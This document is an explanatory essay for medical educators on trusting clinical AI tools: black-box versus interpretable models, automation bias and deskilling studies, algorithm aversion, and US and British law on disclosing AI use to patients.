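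Other models are black boxes because a company keeps them secret, even if the formula is simple. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), is essentially a weighted sum of items from the patient's record, but it belongs to the company that sells the record system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone had independently evaluated it. Outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

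A hospital can insist on seeing a secret formula before it buys the product, or a regulator can require the company to disclose it, but neither can make a complex model simple. The sepsis case suggests that both kinds of model can be tested against what happens to patients. The researchers didn't need to know how the model worked to compare its alerts with patients' outcomes and find that it performed badly.

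### What an explanation can tell a doctor

An interpretable model is one that people can read directly. A simple score for readmission might give three points for heart failure, two for each admission in the past year and one for being over 75. An 80-year-old with heart failure and two recent admissions scores eight, and the doctor can see why, and also what the score leaves out, such as whether the patient lives alone. A generalised additive model is more flexible. It uses a separate curve for each input, such as risk against age, and adds up the results.

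An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe the model, but a reader can still mistake a pattern in the data for a cause. In a well-known case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the prediction to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. A doctor can spot the asthma rule in a readable model and remove it, but one who took the rule as medical fact would wrongly conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

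A heat map is meant to explain the output of a model whose internal workings nobody can interpret. Software can make one by covering a small patch of an image, running the model again and recording how much its score changes. It repeats this across the image and colours the patches that affected the score most. Other methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel were slightly different.

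Heat maps show which part of an image influenced the model, but not what in that part mattered. If the area over the heart lights up on a chest X-ray, the model may have responded to an enlarged heart or to a pacemaker. Sánchez adds that these explanations are approximations made after the prediction, that small changes to the input can alter them, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. He makes the same criticism of SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that estimate how much each item in a patient's record contributed to a risk score.

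A language model's written reasoning is the easiest kind of explanation to read and perhaps the easiest to overrate. The model generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer, so they are not a record of how it reached that answer. Suppose a referral letter mentions that another doctor suspected migraine. The model might answer "migraine" because of that remark, then justify the answer by citing the patient's throbbing pain and dislike of bright light. Both details could be correct, but the reader still wouldn't know that the remark had determined the answer.

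Written reasons are still useful as a list of claims to check. A doctor can confirm that a blood result is quoted correctly or that a cited guideline exists. But Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same thinking as making one. A box drawn around a suspected polyp is easier to check, because the doctor only has to look at it.

### Do doctors need an explanation at all?

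Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that proven accuracy matters more than explanation. Like Katznelson and Gerke, he cites aspirin as a precedent. He adds that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Trials later showed that the theory was wrong. Experienced doctors can't always explain their own judgements either. London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at risk for no proven benefit.

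The comparison with drugs has limits. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can change with the patients, the scanner or a software update. Drug trials also measure what happens to patients, while developers often test a model only on whether its predictions match old records. London's argument is therefore a good defence of a black-box model that has done well in a demanding test at hospitals like the doctor's own. It gives little support to a tool like the sepsis model, which hospitals used without such a test.

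Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in the same year that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation of a black box is, in effect, a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so it must be wrong for some patients, and a doctor can't tell which ones. Rudin also denies that interpretable models usually have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood results.

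London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. If a readable score predicts readmission as well as a black box does, London has no reason to prefer the black box. The choice is harder when the black box is clearly more accurate. This is more likely with scans than with tables of data, and nobody has a readable formula for turning a consultation into a note. Even when a black box is more accurate, a slightly less accurate readable model might lead to better care if doctors could see when it didn't apply to a patient. Experiments are needed to test whether they can, and to measure the gap in accuracy.

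Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) doubt that current explanation methods help a doctor decide about a single patient. A doctor who sees a bright patch on a heat map has to guess what the model found there, and will tend to assume it was what the doctor would have looked for. They think these methods are more useful to developers and auditors who examine a model's behaviour over many cases. They would seek reassurance about safety from thorough testing in the places where doctors will use the tool.

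The best examples of useful explanations fit this view. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, which argues for explanations, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Examining the model revealed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. Such a model could go wrong if a hospital changed when it called the priest, even if its patients were just as ill. Researchers have also used heat maps to investigate models that were supposed to detect COVID-19 on chest images. In both cases, experts studied the model as a whole and had time to follow up what they found, which put them in a much stronger position than a doctor with one patient and a few minutes.

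McCoy and colleagues told students that a model's opacity doesn't excuse a doctor from justifying a decision to the patient. This is compatible with London's position, because justifying a decision doesn't require an account of the model's calculations. A doctor can say how often the tool has been right about similar patients, what other evidence supports its advice, and what will happen if it is wrong. Surgeons routinely justify operations the same way. A doctor who has none of this information can't justify relying on the tool, even if its heat map looks convincing.

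### Do explanations help doctors to notice bad advice?

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure (sudden lung failure). For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was responsible.

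Each clinician saw nine cases, according to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors. Two came without AI advice, to measure the clinician's usual accuracy. Six came with AI advice, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the chest X-ray alongside the AI's prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

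Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The table shows the change in accuracy from the usual 73%, in percentage points.

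| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy more than the standard model raised it, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce that harm. Most of the drop came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians were diagnosing diseases patients didn't have. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had made the faulty explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

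This was an online survey, and the participants were younger than average for their profession and weren't radiologists, who might have understood the heat maps better. The experiment is consistent with Rudin's view, because she objects to adding heat maps to black boxes. But it is a problem for educators who rely on explanations, as Ahmed and Khayal do. If practising clinicians fail to notice that an explanation is plainly absurd, students would need much more than access to explanations.

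### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers choose the errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

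| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. We can't use the figures to estimate how often this happens in hospitals, because no patient's health was at stake and the supposed product made far more errors than a real one would.

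Software can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag an abnormality. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Students should learn to look for what the AI has missed, as well as to question its alerts.

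In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors did about equally badly with the same wrong advice whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so the problem isn't unique to AI. Medical schools have long had to teach juniors to question a confident consultant, and some of that teaching may also apply to AI.

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to read ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers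 had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

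The second group's average includes three cases with good advice. If the bad advice affected accuracy only in the other three, and all six cases were equally hard, those doctors got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. So bad advice lowered their accuracy a lot, but they didn't follow it blindly.

The comparison group in the trial had ChatGPT's unaltered advice. The 14-point drop is therefore the gap between getting good advice and getting advice that is wrong half the time, and it doesn't show that doctors would have done better without AI. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a summary of a talk, wrongly describes the drop as relative to "unassisted physicians". The trial also doesn't show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course and there were no untrained doctors to compare them with.

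Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on the limits of AI, followed by a case to work through with a chatbot. The 185 students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using it. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started badly, and got worse for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the chatbot as less influential than either of these groups did. Students could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether it had improved their diagnoses.

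Doctors may also follow bad advice after getting part of the case right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 radiology residents, who worked from written descriptions of breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate. More senior residents were much less likely to do so. An exam that asked only for the classification would have missed these errors.

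Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether an AI tool has misled them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not track the tool's accuracy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their first reading. When they had changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. This can be reasonable, since agreement from a reliable tool is evidence that the reading is correct, but it is worrying if the resident didn't look at the image again.

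### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

The first direct evidence on this came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some AI systems draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

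Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then had AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, according to the gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the size of the drop suggested a real change in behaviour.

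Zhou's main concern is that the patients before and after may have differed. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the rate slightly, so this difference makes the result look stronger. Unmeasured differences are harder to rule out, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The numbers of advanced adenomas and cancers didn't fall significantly, but both were too rare for a study of this size to show whether they had fallen.

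A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
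|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The researchers had hoped the benefit would last, so the trial is mildly disappointing for anyone who hopes to use AI to teach doctors.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that its effect on unassisted work may fade once the system is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it. The results for the inexperienced doctors are less certain because an average of about 17 months separated their first and last phases, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.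 Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Students who rely on AI for a task may fail to learn how to do it themselves. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, medical students wrote up simulated consultations using note-writing software, and ten of 47 recognised that it might make it harder for them to learn to write a good note. Students learn to decide what matters in a patient's story partly by writing the note, so a school may want them to do it unaided first. Nobody has followed students for long enough to find out whether the order matters.

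### The opposite error

A doctor can also do harm by rejecting correct AI advice. A course that covered only AI failures might well encourage this tendency, known as algorithm aversion, which McGrath and colleagues want teachers to address alongside automation bias.

The best-known evidence comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median scores, 76% with the model and 74% without it, did not differ significantly. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, so the doctors who had it must have ignored a lot of good advice or failed to get it. Goh and colleagues suggest that some doctors wrote poor prompts and others dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure either.

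Other randomised trials of AI in open-ended diagnosis are more favourable than this one, which Sánchez treats as the only one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial that recruited 60 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on AI. Qazi gives the improvement as 27.5 percentage points and credits the training. But since every doctor had taken the course, the gain is better evidence for the model than for the training.

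Rejecting a good tool can delay patients' diagnoses. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial didn't measure deaths or over-diagnosis, so nobody yet knows how many of the extra cancers were worth finding. Even so, a general dislike of black boxes would not be a good enough reason for a hospital to turn down such a system.

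### When is overruling the tool likely to help?

Suppose a doctor and a tool independently judge the same 1,000 cases, and the tool is right in 90% of them and the doctor in 80%.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

In 220 cases, either the doctor or the tool is right but not both, and the tool is right in 160 of them. A doctor who always follows the tool gets 900 cases right, and one who always overrules it gets 800. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give about 850. A doctor who overrules the tool in 40 of the 60 cases where only the doctor is right, and in 20 of the 160 where only the tool is right, gets 920 right, which is more than either would alone.

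Overruling the tool therefore helps only if the doctor can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. A feeling of doubt isn't enough, and neither is the fact that the model is a black box, because that is equally true when it is right. Better reasons include:

- the doctor knows something that the tool doesn't, such as what the patient has just said or how they look;
- the input was faulty, for example a blurred image or another patient's blood result;
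- the patient differs from those on whom the developers tested the tool;
- the tool was designed for a different decision;
- its written reasons include a claim that the doctor has checked and found to be false.

A doctor should also distrust a prediction if the heat map highlights the patient's bones when the question is about pneumonia. But a heat map that highlights the lungs is only weak evidence that the model is right.

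Doctors can often run more tests before deciding whether to follow or overrule a tool. If it warns of a heart attack and the doctor suspects heartburn, a blood test and a heart tracing can help settle the matter. The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Acting on a warning that is probably wrong may be sensible if checking is easy and the disease is deadly. Doctors might also face legal blame for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice.

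### What can students practise?

Some of the habits that educators recommend have at least partial evidence behind them, while others rest on argument alone.

| Habit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer | Hayden and colleagues tried it with 185 students, without a comparison group, and 26 still became less accurate |
| Taking a general course on AI and its limits | The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had done this and were still misled; there was no untrained group |
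| Looking at the tool's explanation | Jabbour and colleagues found no significant protection against biased advice |
| Asking for validation evidence | A recommendation; none of these three experiments tested it |
| Knowing the tool's intended use | A recommendation; none of these three experiments tested it |
| Regularly working without the tool | Follows from the worry about lost skills; the colonoscopy studies didn't test it as a remedy |

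Students are worth teaching to make their own diagnosis before they consult a chatbot, although the evidence for this is thin. If they write down their diagnosis and reasons first, they can compare them with the chatbot's answer, and a teacher can see which students changed their answers and how. They also practise diagnostic reasoning, which they might otherwise fail to develop. But students who have committed to an answer may cling to it, so the habit could reduce automation bias but make them more likely to reject correct advice.

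A class can measure both errors with a small version of Qazi and colleagues' design. The teacher prepares cases with AI advice, some of it wrong, and doesn't tell students which advice is wrong. Each student then learns how often they accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. A student who distrusts everything will do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The teacher should vary the share of wrong advice, because students who always see errors in half the cases may learn to expect that rate from every tool. In some cases, the error should be a missing alert instead of a false one.

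Asking for validation evidence is a different skill because students can do it before there is a patient. *From Algorithm to Bedside* offers seven questions for the purpose. They ask:

1. what decision the tool changes;
2. whether the developers studied patients like the doctor's own;
3. what the model predicts and how they defined the label;
4. what they compared it with;
5. how it performs on outcomes that matter;
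6. what happens when it is wrong;
7. who is accountable for failures.

The sepsis model would make a good exercise. Students could work out what they would have asked the seller, then see what the outside researchers found.

Asking which decision a tool is meant to inform is also the simplest way to learn its intended use. *From Algorithm to Bedside* points out that "predicts deterioration" isn't a sufficient answer, because staff still wouldn't know whether to examine the patient again, order a test or call intensive care. A student who can't say what should happen differently after an alert can't judge whether following it was right.

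Training doctors may not be enough, and the way a tool presents its advice could matter as much. In March 2026, Qazi described another randomised trial, this one of a nudge meant to help doctors adjust how much they trust a model.

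## What should students learn to tell patients, and when is consent needed?

After deciding how far to trust an AI tool, a doctor has to decide what to tell the patient about it. US consent law rarely requires doctors to mention AI, but most patients want to know, and some states now have disclosure laws. Doctors don't need permission for every piece of software used in a patient's care, but they owe patients an honest answer to any question about it, an explanation of any output that affects a choice the patient has to make, and a chance to say no before anyone records them.

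### Telling, explaining and asking

Proposals for teaching AI ethics often use "informed consent" to cover three different duties:

- telling patients that their care involves AI (disclosure), for which a sentence or a notice may be enough;
- explaining what the AI contributed to a decision, including how much weight the doctor gave it and how reliable it is for patients like this one;
- asking permission, which only makes sense if the patient can refuse and still get care.

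A hospital can tell patients that it uses AI, ask for their consent, or explain the tool to them without doing the other two. For example, it might tell every patient that software sorts its scans but let nobody opt out. A doctor who wants to record a conversation has to ask the patient's permission, but may have little to explain.

*What Should the AI Era Doctor Know?* merges these duties in its objective that patients should agree freely whenever a model supplies a prediction. A review of AI in surgery, *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, more carefully separates three questions: whether the patient consents to the operation, whether the AI's role matters to that decision, and whether the use of the patient's data is lawful. A signature on the surgical form settles only the first question.

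### Does US law require doctors to mention AI?

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery and explains its risks thoroughly, but doesn't mention that she based the recommendation partly on a machine learning system. Cohen asks whether the man has given informed consent.

To win a lawsuit over consent, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor failed to disclose a risk the law required them to disclose, that the risk came about, that the patient (or a prudent person in their position) would have chosen differently if told of it, and that no exception, such as an emergency, applied. A patient whose only complaint is that nobody mentioned the software therefore has no claim.

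In about half of US states, doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor customarily would. In the others, they must disclose whatever is "material", meaning that a reasonable patient would consider it significant when deciding. Some states limit the duty to surgery and other invasive procedures, so it wouldn't cover a prescription in those states.

In 2020 Cohen knew of no law that dealt with AI directly, so he compared it with things courts had already considered.

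| What AI might resemble | What would follow | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A journal article or a remembered lecture | No duty, because doctors don't list everything that influenced them | A tool may have far more influence than one article |
| A substitute surgeon, as in *Perna v. Pirozzi*, where colleagues operated instead of the surgeon the patient had requested | A duty to disclose | The case concerned performing surgery, and AI usually advises a doctor without replacing one |
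| A hidden financial interest, as in *Moore v. Regents*, where a doctor planned to develop a cell line from a patient's cells | A duty to disclose | Hospitals usually adopt a tool to help patients |
| An inexperienced surgeon, as in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* | A duty to disclose | Most courts don't require even human surgeons to volunteer their inexperience |

Cohen concludes that failing to mention AI will usually not violate consent law. A patient's claim is more plausible if the doctor falsely denies using AI when asked, if the AI largely makes the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money. It is also somewhat more plausible if the model is a black box. A patient would want to know if a doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball because the toy doesn't work, but Cohen, like London, compares a well-tested black box to aspirin.

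If the law were to change, Cohen would favour disclosure in two situations. The first is when a hospital policy or an insurer's payment rule makes it hard for the doctor to disregard the AI. This is a good reason for disclosure, because the patient thinks the doctor is free to choose. The second is when the doctor lacks good grounds for believing the recommendation. Disclosure seems a poor remedy here, since the doctor shouldn't be relying on the recommendation. Cohen himself asks whether requiring evidence that a tool works would be simpler.

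In October 2025, Sara Gerke, co-author of the six-topic proposal, said in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* that there was still little case law and usually no duty to disclose. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Note in the November 2026 *Michigan Law Review*, argues that courts should require doctors to acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in a judgment. The proposed rule would not give patients a veto or a technical explanation.

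The judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* already requires British doctors to disclose risks that a reasonable patient would find material. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* interprets this duty as covering an AI tool's function, accuracy, autonomy and known limitations. This interpretation extends the judgment, which concerned the risks of childbirth.

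### What do patients want to know?

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults about AI in their care. In the detailed results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 44% thought it extremely important for a provider to tell them about AI, and 27% thought it very important. Only 7% thought it not too important or not at all important.

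Whether people wanted to be told about AI varied with its task. EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI* reports that 81% of respondents wanted to be told about AI that analyses scans or makes a diagnosis, 72% about AI that takes notes during a visit, and 56% about AI that schedules appointments. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* reports that 63% would like more say over whether their care involves AI.

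Surveys like this probably overstate how much AI matters to patients' decisions. Respondents can easily say yes, and they didn't have to consider what they would give up in a short appointment to hear about software. Wanting to know something also doesn't make it material in the legal sense, which depends on whether it would be significant to the patient's choice. Unlike the Pew survey, the experiment Cohen suggested would have people read the same recommendation with or without a mention of AI and say whether they would accept it.

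Opinions also change. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that the share of Americans open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%. Cohen expected views to depend on how common AI is and how much patients know about it, which depends on whether doctors disclose it. If doctors must disclose AI use because patients currently find it surprising, disclosure might make it less surprising and so remove the reason for the rule.

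Interviews show more disagreement than the surveys do. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about. Another wanted to know about the AI so that he could tell when it had influenced the doctor's opinion. A doctor can satisfy both patients by mentioning the AI briefly and offering to say more.

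### Should doctors tell patients every time?

One argument for always telling patients is that they can't ask about something they don't know exists. In the Pew survey, just 16% said a provider had ever used AI in their care, while the AMA's figure for physicians who use it is 81%. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) points out that the 81% combines 72% who reported at least one of 17 uses with 9% who weren't sure which ones their practices had adopted. So the gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, but still large.

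Another argument for telling patients about AI is that it protects their trust. Cohen discusses the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö's view that people will avoid doctors if they fear being given treatment they would have refused. This is a strong reason to respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood, but Cohen doubts that fear of undisclosed software would keep many people away from a clinic. A more likely harm is that a patient finds out later and wonders what else the doctor left out.

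Opponents of disclosure often say that consulting AI is like consulting a colleague, which doctors don't usually mention to patients. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, an interview study of patients, argues that AI tools differ because they are harder to explain, have less consistent proof of benefit, and usually prompt an action the doctor never asked about. This describes an automatic alert well, but it is less true of a chatbot the doctor chose to consult or an image tool that has done well in a large trial.

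Bias may be a separate reason to tell patients that AI is being used. *Race in the Machine*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that it is unjust to manage the health of people of colour with technology that probably encodes past inequity without telling them. Cohen is more doubtful that consent can solve the problem. If a tool gives worse recommendations for Black women, it may be better not to use it on them, and an ordinary doctor often has no way of knowing about the bias.

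There are also strong practical reasons not to tell patients everything. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study, physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their own paperwork. One participant asked whether a surgeon should need permission for each type of suture. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a 60- to 90-second script with a one-sentence disclosure, a plain-language summary and a check that the patient understands. Repeating the script for three tools would take up to four and a half minutes of the appointment.

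Hospitals usually save time on disclosure by using a form. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Bioethics Today), Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London describe "front-door consent", in which patients must accept a long standard document or go elsewhere for care. Patients rarely read or understand these documents, so adding a paragraph on AI would inform few of them, even though the hospital could then say it had disclosed everything.

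A form can also shift responsibility to the patient, who is least able to take it on. Suppose a hospital has never tested its sepsis alert on its own patients, but warns them on its admission form that AI "may make errors". A patient can't test the alert and is probably too ill to look for another hospital. The warning doesn't make the alert safer, and staff may come to treat the signature as a substitute for testing.

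### Matching disclosure to the risk and the choice

Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises a framework from Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and her colleagues. It aims to avoid both hiding the use of AI from patients and overloading them with information. Mello and her colleagues accept that the use of AI may matter to patients, citing surveys in which 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with a doctor who relied on it and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. But they think disclosing every tool is impractical and can erode trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

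The framework therefore ties disclosure to how much harm an error could do and whether the patient could act on the information. Patients who learn that software favours an operation can ask questions, choose another treatment or get a second opinion, but they can do almost nothing if they learn that software helped set the order of a laboratory's work. The framework covers tools that a human oversees, because autonomous AI is still rare in health care.

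This is a better guide than "always" or "never", but its weakness is that how much patients can do depends partly on what the hospital allows. If a hospital offers no alternative to a tool, patients can do less with the information, so there is less reason to tell them about it. Students should therefore ask whether the hospital could reasonably offer a choice, as well as whether it does. The ability to act also matters less when a patient asks a question, because a doctor owes the patient a truthful answer even if it changes nothing.

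*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* proposes a different scale, with simple disclosure for low-risk tools, informed consent or refusal for high-risk ones, and "assent" for those in between. It differs from the framework by Mello and colleagues mainly in that patients would still be told about low-risk tools. A general notice could do this with little effort, provided the doctor still discusses risky decisions with the patient.

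### Why consent depends on the other ethical topics

Weidener and Fischer point out that consent overlaps with the other ethical topics, and this applies to even the simplest statement about a tool. If a doctor says that a tool is right nine times in ten, that helps the patient decide only if it is true for people like her, and someone must have tested the tool on such people to know that. She also needs to know what kind of error the tool makes when it is wrong, since a needless biopsy and a missed cancer are very different errors.

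Respect for autonomy depends on work that comes under justice and non-maleficence, such as measuring a tool's accuracy for different groups of patients. If nobody has measured its accuracy for older women, even a doctor who communicates well cannot tell an older woman how accurate it is for her. Students should practise telling patients that nobody knows in such cases.

Weidener and Fischer treat consent as part of shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient compare the options based on what the patient values. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, also propose that the law move towards shared decision-making. In this approach, the conversation centres on the patient's choice, and the doctor discusses the software where it affects that choice. To obtain consent properly, a student needs to ask about the patient's concerns, such as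 a fear of surgery, and not only give facts about an algorithm.

### Which disclosure laws apply in December 2026?

Some US states have passed laws rather than wait for the courts. California's AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August 2026. Texas has two laws, SB 1188 and HB 149. The table follows the wording in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) and the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* and *H.B. No. 149*.

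| Law | In force since | Trigger | What the patient must receive | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | 1 January 2025 | A hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health | A notice that AI generated the message, and instructions for contacting a human | A licensed provider has read and reviewed the message |
| Texas SB 1188 | 1 September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record | Disclosure that the practitioner uses AI | None stated |
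| Texas HB 149 | 1 January 2026 | A provider uses AI "in relation to" a health service or treatment | A clear notice, by the first day of the service, that the patient is interacting with AI | In an emergency, the notice can come later |

None of these provisions requires the doctor to ask permission or explain how the AI affected a decision. California's law covers messages, so it doesn't apply when a doctor uses a risk score and then talks to the patient in person. SB 1188 does apply to a risk score used for diagnosis, even if the doctor checks it.

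Under California's exception, a chatbot's explanation of a blood test needs a label if it goes straight to the patient, but not if a doctor reviews it first, even if the doctor is tired and only skims it. The exception rests on the assumption that a doctor who has reviewed a message has taken responsibility for it. This is reasonable if the review is careful, but the evidence on automation bias suggests that people often approve wrong outputs.

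HB 149 is confusingly worded. It applies when a provider uses AI in relation to care, but the notice must tell patients that they are "interacting" with AI, and a patient doesn't obviously interact with software that reads a scan in another building. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the law as covering treatment in which the patient interacts with AI. But *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, suggests that the law could affect virtually any AI system connected with care. Another firm, Reed Smith, calls the language "clunky" and expects the authorities to apply the law to organisations that use AI in relation to care. Until someone settles the matter, disclosure is the cautious choice in Texas.

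Patients can't sue under HB 149. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it in court, after giving the provider 60 days to fix the problem. Under SB 1188, penalties range from up to $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for knowingly using health information for financial gain. A practitioner who breaks the law three times can also lose their licence.

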